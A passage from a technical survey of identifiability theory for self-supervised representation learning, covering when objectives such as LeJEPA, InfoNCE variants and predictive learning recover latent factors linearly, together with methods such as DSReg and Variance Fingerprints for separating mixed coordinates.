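A classifier with weights $w_i$ and scale $\beta$ uses $\beta\,(w_i-w_j)^\top g(x)$ as its estimate of the same quantity. This is in effect the subtraction argument with the true process in place of the second model. An ideal classifier's estimate equals the true value for every pair of classes, so if the class vectors are numerous and spread out enough, the embedding $g(x)$ must be linear in $z$.

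This covers ordinary supervised classification and DIET, a self-supervised method that treats every training image as its own class and trains the network to identify the image from an augmented copy. In this model, images of the same class have the same distribution of latent vectors, so their weight vectors end up equal. The labels don't have to be meaningful, but to determine $N$ coordinates, the differences between class vectors must span $N$ dimensions, which takes at least $N+1$ classes with distinct vectors.

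In simulations with class labels, a linear probe recovered the latent vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.998 in five dimensions, 0.972 in ten and 0.821 in twenty. Making the classes five times as concentrated ($\kappa=50$ instead of 10) reduced the five-dimensional score to 0.655. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that samples then overlap too much around the class centres. Another possible reason is that such classes are easy to tell apart, so the loss depends little on where an embedding lies within its class.

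They also trained networks to predict only the category of an object in several image datasets, then tried to predict other factors linearly from the embeddings. In Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, linear predictions of object size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 for predictions from raw pixels. In MPI3D-real, the correlations were 0.83 for horizontal position and 0.71 for vertical position. Linear probes on ImageNet classifiers did better than chance on most of the factors that people had annotated in the photographs. The ImageNet result is much weaker evidence for linear identifiability, since a probe can beat chance even when the embedding is a strongly nonlinear function of the factors.

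### Gaussian factors and LeJEPA

LeJEPA, which combines alignment with a Gaussian regulariser, needs no labels or negatives. Klindt and colleagues proved when it gives linear recovery. They take $N$ independent standard normal factors and generate the second view's factors by

$$z'=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The encoder minimises $\mathbb{E}\lVert h(z')-h(z)\rVert^2$, subject to the constraint that $h(z)$ is also standard normal. Since this fixes the variance of each coordinate, minimising the distance is the same as maximising the correlation between the two views' embeddings.

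The proof splits each coordinate of $h$ into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials. These are polynomials of normal variables that are uncorrelated with each other. The part of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$ between views. If a fraction $w_d$ of a coordinate's variance has degree $d$, its total correlation is

$$w_1\rho+w_2\rho^2+w_3\rho^3+\dots\le\rho,$$

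and equality holds only if the coordinate is linear.

For example, the cubed embedding is $c^3=3c+(c^3-3c)$, where the linear part has variance 9 and the cubic part has variance 6. Their shares of the variance are therefore $w_1=0.6$ and $w_3=0.4$. With $\rho=0.9$, the correlation between views is $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.729=0.83$, compared with 0.9 for $c$ itself. After rescaling to unit variance, the loss is 0.34 for the cube and 0.20 for the linear embedding. The fraction $w_1$ is also the $R^2$ of the linear probe, so in this case the loss penalises the part of the embedding that a linear probe can't use.

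Klindt and colleagues conclude that the loss is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and that an encoder reaches this minimum exactly when $h(z)=Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$. The result does not assume that the encoder is smooth or even continuous. The loss does not determine $Q$, for the same reason as in the first example of elongation and hue.

The proof uses only the covariance of the embedding, so it also applies to methods that just decorrelate the coordinates. In the earlier example, the embedding $(c_1,(c_1^2-1)/\sqrt2)$ minimised the Barlow Twins loss even though it left out roundness, $c_2$. If elongation and roundness both fluctuate with $\rho=0.9$, the squared coordinate has a correlation of 0.81. Replacing it with roundness raises the correlation to 0.9, so an ideal encoder keeps both factors.

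This depends on the factors varying equally between views. If elongation has a correlation of 0.99 between views and roundness has 0.9, squared elongation has a correlation of 0.98. An encoder with a covariance penalty then does better by storing elongation and its square than by storing elongation and roundness. The full Gaussian constraint still rules out that embedding, because its values lie on a parabola.

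#### Why only the Gaussian?

Klindt and colleagues' uniqueness result is a converse. It covers all settings in which the factors are independent, both views have the same distribution, and each factor changes by a deterministic step plus independent noise. If every optimal embedding with identity covariance is linear in such a setting, the factors must be Gaussian. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian factors are the ones that cannot be separated.

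The reason is that alignment favours functions that change slowly between views. For a factor with density $p$ that drifts in small random steps, the slowest function $\varphi$ satisfies

$$\varphi''+(\log p)'\,\varphi'=-\lambda\varphi$$

for the smallest possible $\lambda>0$. A linear embedding requires $\varphi(z)=z$, after centring. Substituting this gives $(\log p)'=-\lambda z$, and integrating gives $p(z)\propto e^{-\lambda z^2/2}$, which is a Gaussian.

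For other distributions the slowest function is monotonic but curved, sometimes only slightly. For example, if a factor $z$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$ and drifts in small steps, turning back at the ends, its slowest function is $\sin(\pi z/2)$. Linear regression recovers $z$ from this function with an $R^2$ of 0.986, so recovery is no longer exact, but a practitioner using a linear probe would hardly notice the error.

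The uniqueness result is also specific to this loss and this kind of noise. Zimmermann and colleagues recover uniform factors in a box up to an affine map, using a contrastive loss that matches the partner's whole distribution. Near the walls of the box, their fluctuations do not have the additive form that Klindt and colleagues assume.

#### How much error do imperfect training and data cause?

Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum (adjusted for the embedding's variance), and let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between the embedding's covariance matrix and the identity. For a centred embedding of the Gaussian factors, Klindt and colleagues proved that some rotation or reflection $Q$ satisfies

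$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h(z)-Qz\rVert^2\le D+(\varepsilon+D)^2,\qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, $\delta=0.018$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the bound is about 0.12, summed over all the coordinates. With $\rho=0.99$ and the same $\delta$, $D$ alone is 0.91. Almost identical views provide little information about whether the embedding is curved, so the excess loss can be small even when the distortion is large.

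The bound doesn't require the embedding to be Gaussian, so it can still apply to trained LeJEPA embeddings, which were found not to match their intended distribution. But it requires a covariance near the identity, so it is of little use for embeddings that are far from isotropic.

In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, both LeJEPA's regulariser and VICReg gave a linear $R^2$ above 0.999. With 4,096 factors, both dropped to about 0.66, but increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 examples restored LeJEPA's score to 0.999. InfoNCE scored 0.65 with 64 factors and 0.73 with 2,048, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe on the raw observations in the 2,048-factor case. Klindt and colleagues attribute InfoNCE's lower scores to the fixed width of its kernel. The encoder in these tests was of the same type as the renderer, which removes one possible source of failure on real images.

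In a harder test, Klindt and colleagues sampled pairs of joint angles for a two-joint robot arm from the Gaussian model and rendered them as images. The linear $R^2$ was 0.95 at $\rho=0.99$ and 0.67 at $\rho=0.3$. We could not have predicted from the bound alone that very similar views work best, because the bound takes $\delta$ as given and training may reach different values of $\delta$ at different correlations.

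When the pairs instead came from the movements of a trained robot controller, the results depended on the time between frames. With frames eight apart, a linear probe recovered the two angles with scores of 0.80 and 0.78. With consecutive frames, the scores were 0.71 and $-0.03$. These data violate several assumptions, because the angles are not Gaussian, fluctuate at different rates and have limits, so the experiment can't show which violation lowered the scores.

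Klindt and colleagues also varied the width of the embedding when there were eight factors. With fewer than eight outputs, the encoder kept a subspace of the factors and lost the rest. Adding outputs beyond eight did not improve recovery, but it made it possible to infer the number of factors from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the embedding's covariance. The quantity $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which measures how many directions the embedding effectively uses, equalled the number of outputs up to eight and fell below it beyond that. Computing this quantity doesn't require knowing the factors, but Klindt and colleagues tested it only on simulated data that fit the model.

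### Factors on spheres and circles

Many factors are not Gaussian because of their geometry. A viewing direction is a point on a sphere, and a joint angle is a point on a circle, so 359 degrees lies next to 1 degree. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to such shapes. In its setting, the factors drift randomly along the surface, and the training objective matches the distribution of the embeddings to that of the factors. Recovery is linear, up to a rotation or reflection that maps the surface to itself, if the coordinates of the surrounding space are the functions that change most slowly during this drift and no nonlinear function changes equally slowly.

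Uniform distributions on spheres and on tori made of equal-sized circles meet this condition. The Gaussian is therefore unique only among factors in Euclidean space with additive noise.

The sphere also tolerates imperfect training better than the Gaussian. If $\rho$ is the correlation of the linear functions between views and $\rho_{\text{nl}}$ is that of the most correlated nonlinear functions, an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ allows a nonlinear error of at most $\varepsilon/[2(\rho-\rho_{\text{nl}})]$. For $\rho=0.9$, $\rho_{\text{nl}}$ is 0.81 for the Gaussian and 0.73 for the sphere in three-dimensional space, so the sphere's bound is about half as large. This advantage shrinks as the dimension grows.

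Nicollier and colleagues tested three kinds of factors with three target distributions, using images of a sliding robot, a rabbit seen from different directions, and a two-joint arm. The table gives the $R^2$ for recovering the factors with a linear map.

| True factors | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian position (2 coordinates) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
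| Direction on a sphere (3 coordinates) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles on a torus (4 coordinates) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target always did best, but the 0.996 for the torus covers only five of ten runs. The other five averaged 0.597 and had a higher alignment loss, so an engineer could have detected the failure without knowing the angles.

Some of the scores are low because the encoder has too few outputs. The Gaussian target here has two dimensions, and a linear map from two numbers can recover at most two of a direction's three equally variable coordinates, which limits $R^2$ to about 0.67. For the torus, the limit is 0.50 with the Gaussian target and 0.75 with the spherical one. The measured scores are close to these limits, at 0.669, 0.493 and 0.737 respectively. Adding a third dimension to the Gaussian target would make exact matching impossible for directions,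 because a continuous encoder can't spread a two-dimensional set over a three-dimensional Gaussian.

Another experiment shows that the shape of the target matters even when the embedding has enough outputs. The factors lay on a product of two 64-dimensional spheres, which has 130 coordinates. A 130-dimensional Gaussian target gave an $R^2$ of 0.79, compared with 0.97 for the matching target. But choosing the matching target in practice requires knowing the geometry of the factors in advance.

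### Signals that change at random

The linear results above leave out style, an important part of the original problem, because every factor in them carries over from one view to the next, with some noise. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues includes style, but it requires the content to stay exactly the same across views.

*Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) combines the two. For example, a film might show an object that slowly changes shape. Each new shape is close to the last but partly random, and a new hue appears in every frame. Earlier frames carry some information about the next shape, though not enough to predict it exactly, and none about the next hue. Mikulasch and Zenke call the shape the *signal* $s$ and the hue the *nuisance* $n$.

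Write $u$ for the true context that determines what to expect of the signal, such as the earlier shapes. One encoder turns the current frame into $z$, and another network turns the observed context into $z_u$. The theorem assumes the following:

1. *Private nuisance.* Once the signal is known, the nuisance is independent of the context.
2. *Matching families.* The true distribution of $s$ given $u$ and the learned distribution of $z$ given $z_u$ belong to exponential families, a class that includes Gaussians. In the Gaussian case, the mean may depend on the context in any way, but the covariance is fixed.
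3. *Ideal training.* The embeddings follow the learned model exactly, and $z$ and $z_u$ share all the information that the signal and context share, which is finite.
4. *Varied contexts.* Different contexts shift the predicted signal in every direction.
5. *No redundant signal.* Within any one context, the signal does not lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace (in general, this applies to the statistics that define the exponential family).

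In the Gaussian case, it follows that

$$s=Az+b,$$

where $A$ is a matrix with as many independent rows as there are signal factors. The embedding needs at least that many dimensions.

Mikulasch and Zenke regard the third assumption as the strongest. It replaces the usual requirement that the renderer be invertible, since an image only has to preserve what it shares with the context. It also excludes the original case, in which content is exactly constant across views, because two views that share a continuous factor exactly have infinite mutual information. The new theorem therefore complements the earlier one rather than generalising it.

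The first assumption allows the nuisance to depend on the signal. For example, long objects may tend to be blue. But it is stricter than the earlier condition on style. If hue shifts only slightly from one frame to the next, past frames help to predict it even when the shape is known. Von Kügelgen and colleagues can treat such a hue as style, but here it violates the private nuisance assumption and has to count as signal.

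#### Information and distribution matching

The training objective has two parts:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z,z_u)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(z,z_u)\big]+I[z;z_u].$$

The first part is largest when the actual distribution $q$ of the embeddings matches the learned model $p_\theta$. The second part is the mutual information between the embedding and its context. With a Gaussian predictor of fixed variance, this simplifies to the usual combination of alignment and entropy, except that training aligns $z$ with a prediction of $z$.

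Maximising information ensures that the embedding contains the signal, and matching the distribution makes the signal linearly readable, but neither is enough alone. An encoder that outputs the cube of each signal factor retains all the information about the context, but a linear probe can't recover the signal exactly. An encoder that outputs only a normally distributed nuisance can match a Gaussian model perfectly, with a predictor that always gives the same mean, but its embedding contains no information about the signal.

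The proof begins with the information. At the optimum, $z$ contains everything that $s$ does about the context, and nothing more. This means that a change of context from $u_0$ to $u$ alters their probabilities by the same factor:

$$\frac{p(s\mid u)}{p(s\mid u_0)}=\frac{p(z\mid u)}{p(z\mid u_0)} .$$

For a Gaussian signal with mean $\mu(u)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logarithm of the left side is

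$$\big(\mu(u)-\mu(u_0)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}s+\text{constant}.$$

Because the covariance is the same in every context, the quadratic terms cancel and the logarithm of the right side is linear in $z$. Each context therefore gives one linear equation relating $s$ and $z$, and varied contexts give enough equations to solve for $s$. Roeder and colleagues used the same subtraction argument with labels instead of contexts. The last step extends the equations from the reference context to all contexts.

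#### The nuisance can stay

**The theorem recovers the signal by a linear map without requiring the encoder to discard the nuisance.** Suppose there is one signal factor $s$ and one independent nuisance value $v$, and the embedding is

$$z=\Big(\frac{s+v}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{s-v}{\sqrt2}\Big).$$

Both coordinates depend on the nuisance, but $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ gives the signal $s$ exactly. This embedding does not satisfy block-identifiability, because it contains more than the signal. That makes little difference for a linear probe, provided there are enough labels to find the right direction. The nuisance would still affect a method that compares whole embeddings by distance.

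In the Gaussian case, Mikulasch and Zenke proved that some invertible affine map always splits the embedding into the signal and a remainder that is independent of both signal and context. If the embedding and the signal have the same number of dimensions, there is no remainder and $A$ is invertible. A wider embedding may keep some nuisance, and the entropy term rewards this, as in the earlier calculation with a spare coordinate. The theorem requires the embedding to have no more dimensions than the signal and nuisance combined, because a wider one could not match a Gaussian exactly.

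The error of the best linear readout is also bounded when training is imperfect. Suppose the signal factors are standard normal, the context predicts a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance in each direction, and the embedding has the same dimension as the signal. If the objective falls short of its maximum by $\Delta$, the readout's total squared error is at most $(e^{2\Delta}-1)/\rho^2$. For $\Delta=0.05$ this is 0.13 when $\rho=0.9$ but 1.17 when $\rho=0.3$, so the bound loosens quickly as the signal becomes harder to predict.

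#### The choice of entropy estimator

To test the theorem, Mikulasch and Zenke simulated short sequences in which the signal rotated and fluctuated with $\rho=0.9$, and 15 nuisance variables took new values at every step. A fixed random network combined the signal and nuisance variables into 100-dimensional observations. The embedding had the same dimension as the signal. The table gives the linear $R^2$ for the signal, averaged over five runs, for four ways of estimating the entropy.

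| Entropy estimator | 5 signal factors | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant of the covariance | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Stein | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The kernel density estimator corresponds to contrastive methods such as SimCLR, and the log-determinant to VICReg. The Stein estimator computes how to increase the entropy without first estimating the density. Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimates become unreliable in high dimensions, which is consistent with the poor scores Klindt and colleagues found for InfoNCE. The log-determinant measures entropy correctly only if the embeddings are Gaussian, which they should be in this simulation.

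In simulations with five signal factors and five nuisance variables, the estimator also determined how cleanly the signal separated from the rest of a wider embedding. With 128 outputs, a linear probe recovered the signal with an $R^2$ of about 0.99 under every estimator. Mikulasch and Zenke then removed the directions the probe had used and fitted a second probe. Its $R^2$ was 0.02 with the log-determinant and 0.05 with Stein, but 0.99 with the other two estimators, which had stored the signal more than once.

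Weakly predictable signals were harder to recover. When one of five signal factors had a correlation of only 0.5 between steps, the nearest-neighbour method recovered it with a score of 0.89, but the log-determinant method did not recover it at all. The log-determinant method recovered the other four almost perfectly, so the average score would have hidden this failure. Nuisance variables that persisted over time also made the signal harder to recover. When two of them had a correlation of 0.8 between steps, they displaced part of the signal in a five-dimensional embedding, and the Stein method's signal score fell from 0.995 to 0.84.

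Mikulasch and Zenke tested this with pairs of images from Causal3DIdent. Within each pair, either the object's position, rotation and hue were correlated, or the three properties of its surroundings were. All other factors, including the object's class, varied freely. With the Stein estimator, linear probes recovered every signal factor with a score of at least 0.92, including spotlight hue (0.94), which earlier encoders had discarded even when it was content. The encoder also kept some nuisance factors, such as one coordinate of the object's position (0.64) when only the surroundings were signal. With the log-determinant, spotlight hue scored only 0.57.

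The last test used videos of a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with random changes to its colour, the camera and the background. The robot's movements do not follow the Gaussian model exactly, so the theorem does not guarantee a linear readout. With the Stein estimator, a linear probe recovered the robot's position variables with an $R^2$ of 0.85 from 16 outputs and 0.94 from 128. Mikulasch and Zenke suggest that the encoding is slightly curved and that a wider embedding makes it easier to find directions that are linear in the true factors. The cubed embedding shows how extra outputs can help. Linear regression recovers $c$ with an $R^2$ of 0.60 from $c^3$ alone, and 0.77 from $c^3$ and $c^5$ together.

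## When is it enough to recover only some of the factors?

An embedding that satisfies block-identifiability leaves out style and may mix the content factors in any invertible way. For tasks where the label depends on the image only through content, a predictor trained on this embedding can still, in principle, do as well as one trained on the image itself.

The proof is short. Let $y$ be the label and $\hat c=h(c)$ the embedding, and assume that

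$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid c).$$

For any loss, the best prediction for an image $x$ minimises the expected loss under $p(y\mid x)$. By assumption this distribution depends only on $c$, so the best prediction is some function $\varphi(c)$. A predictor that outputs $\varphi(h^{-1}(\hat c))$ makes this best prediction for every image. No predictor using $\hat c$ can do better, because the encoder computes $\hat c$ from $x$.

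The assumption allows the label to correlate with style. Suppose the label is whether an object is long, and long objects tend to be blue. Hue then helps predict the label, but it adds nothing once the shape is known.

The argument doesn't account for how complicated $h^{-1}$ may be, which is why the linear recovery theorems matter in practice. Suppose there are two independent standard normal content factors and the label is the sign of the first. If the embedding twists the plane into the spiral described earlier, it loses no information, and a flexible predictor with enough labels can learn to predict the label perfectly. But the best linear classifier with a boundary through the origin is right only about 57% of the time.

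The task must also really depend on content alone. Someone sorting ripe fruit from unripe fruit needs colour, which colour distortion turns into style.

### The argument for discarding the rest

Sufficiency shows that discarding style does no harm in such tasks, but not that it helps. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give a reason to discard it. They call an embedding $z$ *sufficient* if it holds as much information about the label as the image does, $I(z;y)=I(x;y)$. It is *minimal* if no other sufficient embedding holds less information about the image. A *nuisance* is a variable $n$ that affects the image but is independent of the label. They proved that every sufficient embedding satisfies

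$$I(z;n)\le I(z;x)-I(x;y).$$

To see why, note that $z$ gets all its information about the nuisance and the label from the image, so

$$I(z;x)\ge I(z;n,y)=I(z;n)+I(z;y\mid n).$$

Since the nuisance and the label are independent, $I(z;y\mid n)$ is at least $I(z;y)$, which equals $I(x;y)$ by sufficiency.

For example, if there are ten equally common classes and the image determines the class, $I(x;y)$ is $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits. A sufficient embedding that holds 5 bits of information about the image can hold at most 1.7 bits about any nuisance, and one that holds 3.3 bits can hold none. Achille and Soatto also proved that, when the image determines the label, the bound holds with equality for some nuisance. A sufficient embedding is then invariant to all nuisances if and only if it is minimal.

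The bound is useful only when $I(z;x)$ is finite. A noiseless encoder with continuous outputs can hold infinitely many bits, so the bound doesn't limit the encoders in the content and style theorems. A hue correlated with the label isn't a nuisance by this definition.

A minimal embedding for one label is also a poor choice for other tasks. In the ten-class example it holds only the class, so it can't be used to measure elongation. Self-supervised training has to produce an embedding before anyone has chosen the tasks. If those tasks depend only on content, but any content factor might be needed, the smallest sufficient embedding is an invertible function of the whole content block. Block-identifiability means recovering such a function, so in this case it is the right goal rather than a partial success.

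Reizinger and colleagues complain that identifiability researchers largely ignore the possibility that some factors may not matter for later tasks. They write that these researchers aim to recover every factor and take an unfavourable view of partial results, such as those of von Kügelgen and colleagues and Daunhawer and colleagues.

Accurate predictions don't show that an embedding is minimal. Sevetlidis (2026) demonstrates this in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* by appending an arbitrary quantity, such as hue, to an embedding and letting the predictor ignore it. Every prediction stays the same, but the embedding is no longer minimal or invariant to hue. To find out whether an encoder has discarded style, one has to examine the embedding directly.

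### Recovering factors that change by different amounts

Rusak and colleagues argue that an encoder meant for every kind of task should keep style as well as content. They link the loss of style to the difficulty models such as CLIP have with low-level vision and with matching attributes to the right objects.

They also replace the sharp division between content and style with a continuum. Heavy cropping changes some factors drastically, blur changes sharpness moderately, and neither is meant to change the class. Pairs are *anisotropic* if different factors change by different amounts. In their model the factors $z$ lie on a sphere, and the factors $\tilde z$ of the second view have density

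$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i(\tilde z_i-z_i)^2\Big).$$

A factor with a large $\lambda_i$ hardly changes between views and so behaves like content, while a factor with a small $\lambda_i$ behaves like style.

AnInfoNCE measures the distance between two embeddings in the same way, with its learned weights in place of the $\lambda_i$. A difference in a stable coordinate is stronger evidence that two images are not partners than a difference in a variable coordinate. Ordinary InfoNCE treats both differences alike. Rusak and colleagues proved that ideal training with AnInfoNCE recovers all the factors, up to rotations and reflections among factors with equal $\lambda_i$. So if the $\lambda_i$ are all different, each factor gets its own coordinate.

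This is compatible with the theorem that the representation excludes style, because that theorem assumes the encoder has only as many outputs as there are content factors. Here the encoder has enough outputs for all the factors, and even the most variable ones provide some evidence about which views belong together.

In a simulation with five stable and five variable factors, InfoNCE recovered almost nothing about the variable ones ($R^2\approx0$), while AnInfoNCE recovered both groups well. On generated digits whose ten factors each changed by a different amount, the linear $R^2$ was 0.997 for AnInfoNCE and 0.774 for InfoNCE.

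The results on photographs were mixed. The last column gives the average accuracy of the augmentation probes described earlier, where guessing scores 50%.

| Training images | Loss | Class accuracy | Augmentation detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

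On ImageNet, AnInfoNCE lost 9.2 points of class accuracy and gained only 4.9 points in detecting augmentations. The sufficiency argument implies that style is unnecessary for predicting the class, but it doesn't imply that keeping style would lower accuracy, because a linear classifier with enough labels could give the extra information no weight.

Other experiments by Rusak and colleagues suggest that the augmentations are responsible. On Causal3DIdent with combined augmentations, switching to AnInfoNCE reduced class accuracy from 1.00 to 0.84 and raised the $R^2$ of a flexible probe for the latent factors from 0.51 to 0.65. When they made the pairs by changing the latents directly, the switch left class accuracy at 1.00 and raised the $R^2$ from 0.24 to 0.94. With small crops alone, the switch improved both scores, although class accuracy reached only 0.37.

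They suspect that combining several augmentations changes the factors in ways that one weight per coordinate cannot describe. So keeping style doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, but AnInfoNCE does reduce it when used with the combinations of augmentations that photographs seem to need.

### The cost of mixed coordinates

Even if an embedding contains every factor a task needs, the factors may be mixed together. Smith gives the example of two encoders. One outputs an object's horizontal position $p$ and vertical position $q$, and the other outputs their sum $a=p+q$ and difference $b=p-q$. Any linear prediction from the positions is also a linear prediction from the sum and difference:

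$$w_1p+w_2q=\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\,a+\frac{w_1-w_2}{2}\,b .$$

Mixing therefore has no effect on the best prediction from the whole vector. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, proved that the same holds for a finite set of labels. Suppose an invertible matrix relates two embeddings, and a linear predictor is fitted to each by maximum likelihood without regularisation. If the best fit is unique, both predictors give identical outputs, so a standard linear probe can't detect the mixing.

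Mixing does matter for editing. Suppose the object is at $p=3$ and $q=1$, so $a=4$ and $b=2$. Raising $a$ by 2 while keeping $b$ fixed moves the object diagonally, to $p=4$ and $q=2$. To move it only horizontally, one has to change $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, and working that out requires knowing how the encoder mixed the positions. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one coordinate mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

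Mixed coordinates are also hard to interpret. Someone who monitors $a$ can't tell horizontal from vertical movement and misses a move to the right that comes with an equal move down.

Mixing the factors can also hurt prediction when labels are scarce and each task uses only a few factors. Suppose the label depends on five of 100 factors. The correct linear predictor has five nonzero weights if the factors are separate, but 100 after a typical rotation mixes them. With few labels, a penalty that favours predictors with few nonzero weights can be used to reduce overfitting. This penalty suits separate factors but biases the predictor when they are mixed.

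In simulations by Lachapelle and colleagues, combining separate factors with a sparsity penalty gave the best predictions when tasks used 5% of the factors and had very few labelled examples. With more labels, all the methods they compared performed about equally well.

They also proved that sparse tasks can separate the factors. The engineer trains one encoder on many labelled tasks and requires each task's linear predictor to use no more coordinates than the task has relevant factors. Under their conditions, only an encoder that separates the factors can make perfect predictions within this limit. For every factor, the tasks that don't use it must between them use all the other factors. If the factors are elongation, roundness and hue, one task for each pair is enough. If every task that uses elongation also uses roundness, the condition fails and the two may stay mixed.

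In experiments on Shapes3D, this approach still separated the factors when they were strongly correlated, whereas a method based on independent component analysis did much worse. But the first approach needs labels for many tasks, which self-supervised learning is meant to avoid.

### Separating factors by recorded augmentation strengths

Two methods published in October 2026 separate factors without labels. Smith's method, *Variance Fingerprints*, uses the recorded augmentation strengths described earlier. Each source image has a fixed strength $s$. For example, horizontal position might vary between its views with variance $e^s$ and vertical position with variance $e^{2s}$. If the two fluctuate independently, the covariance of their sum and difference across views of one image is

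$$\operatorname{Cov}(p+q,\;p-q)=e^s-e^{2s}.$$

This covariance is zero for $s=0$ but about $-4.7$ for $s=1$. The model requires the coordinates to fluctuate independently for every image, so it rules out the sum and difference as coordinates. If both variances were $e^s$, the covariance would always be zero and this mixture would be allowed. A constant ratio between the variances would also allow such a mixture, because rescaling one coordinate would make the variances equal.

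In general, the logarithm of each factor's variance is a linear function of one or more strengths, and the slopes are the factor's *fingerprint*. Smith's theorem shows that factors with different fingerprints are separated, but factors with the same fingerprint may stay mixed. In training, the encoder learns to match each view to its source image, taking into account how widely that image's views should vary. Another loss term makes the observed variances match the predicted ones.

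To measure separation, Smith matches each coordinate to one factor and averages the absolute correlations. A score of 1 means every coordinate is a linear function of its matched factor. Coordinates that mix factors can still score fairly high. For example, if two positions are independent and have equal variance, their sum and difference score 0.71.

On dSprites, the method had to separate horizontal position, vertical position and size. Varying the strengths moderately between images raised the separation score from 0.837 to 0.932, while the $R^2$ for predicting the factors from the whole embedding fell only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85. With the largest variation in strengths, the separation score fell to 0.58 and the $R^2$ to 0.39. The shifts were also much larger in that setting, so we can't tell which change caused the failure.

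To use the method, the engineer has to know the factors in advance and have a transformation that targets each one. This is easy for the position of a sprite and much harder for the pose of an animal in a photograph. Smith did not test natural images.

### Separating factors by the pixels they affect

DSReg, a method by Zheng and colleagues, works on an already trained encoder. It builds on Klindt and colleagues' result that ideal LeJEPA training recovers independent Gaussian factors up to a rotation. Because the distribution of the embeddings doesn't determine this rotation, DSReg uses information about which pixels change when each coordinate changes.

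A factor's *footprint* is the set of pixels it can affect. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, the lighting affects all of them, and the position of a cup affects 100. If each factor has its own coordinate, the two footprints contain 1,100 pixels in total. If both coordinates mix lighting and position, each one affects all 1,000 pixels, for a total of 2,000. DSReg therefore looks for the rotation with the smallest total.

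Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two footprints are identical. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as in the example. The theorem also assumes that no pixel has effects from different factors that cancel exactly in every image. Such cancellation can occur if pixels respond linearly. For example, if a pixel's brightness is $p+q$, changing $p-q$ alone doesn't affect it.

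In practice the method has three steps:

1. Choose a sample of images and find the nearest neighbours of each one in the embedding space.
2. Use regression on these neighbours to estimate how strongly each pixel, or group of pixels, responds to each coordinate.
3. Find the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute responses.

None of this requires a decoder, labels or retraining. The table gives the separation score for both methods and the $R^2$ for predicting the factors from the whole embedding. The $R^2$ comes from a nearest-neighbour predictor for Variance Fingerprints and a linear predictor for DSReg.

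| Method | Images | Separation before | Separation after | $R^2$ from whole embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance Fingerprints | dSprites | 0.837 | 0.932 | 0.88 before, 0.85 after |
| DSReg | Coloured parts that vary in brightness | 0.625 | 0.958 | 0.92, unchanged |
| DSReg | Objects moving along separate lanes | 0.591 | 0.961 | 0.92, unchanged |
| DSReg | Shapes3D | 0.640 | 0.921 | 0.86, unchanged |

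The $R^2$ for DSReg can't change, because a rotation preserves all the information a linear predictor can use. Methods that use only the embeddings didn't separate the factors. In a test with exactly Gaussian factors, three such methods scored between 0.62 and 0.64, no better than the original embedding (0.65), while DSReg scored 0.90.

Zheng and colleagues also tested predictors that could use only one coordinate, chosen with a handful of labels. For the coloured parts, the average $R^2$ rose from $-0.08$ to 0.88. A controller that could use a few coordinates at a time improved less, with its error falling from 0.63 to 0.52.

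DSReg gets the extra information it needs from the structure of the images, so that information is only available if the factors affect different pixels. The coloured parts and the separate lanes ensure this. If a single object can move anywhere, its horizontal and vertical positions can both affect every pixel the object can reach. The two positions in Smith's example therefore have the same footprint, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The practical version may still separate such factors, because it measures how strongly pixels respond and not only whether they do.

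On dSprites, which has one moving shape, DSReg reached a separation score of only about 0.60. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the original encoder, from which a linear predictor could recover the factors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.53. Identical footprints may also have contributed.

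## How does ignoring style reduce the data a model needs?

If a label depends only on content, leaving style out of the embedding removes no information needed to predict it. With unlimited labels, removing style doesn't improve predictions, because a probe can learn to give style no weight. With few labels the gain can be large, and for a linear probe we can calculate it exactly. A separate question is how many unlabelled images are needed to train the encoder, and whether better augmentations can reduce that number.

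### The cost of irrelevant features

Suppose an embedding has $d$ coordinates that follow a Gaussian distribution, and a label is a weighted sum of them plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An engineer estimates the weights by least squares from $n$ labelled examples. Even a perfect predictor has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$ on new examples. For $n>d+1$, the expected excess over that is

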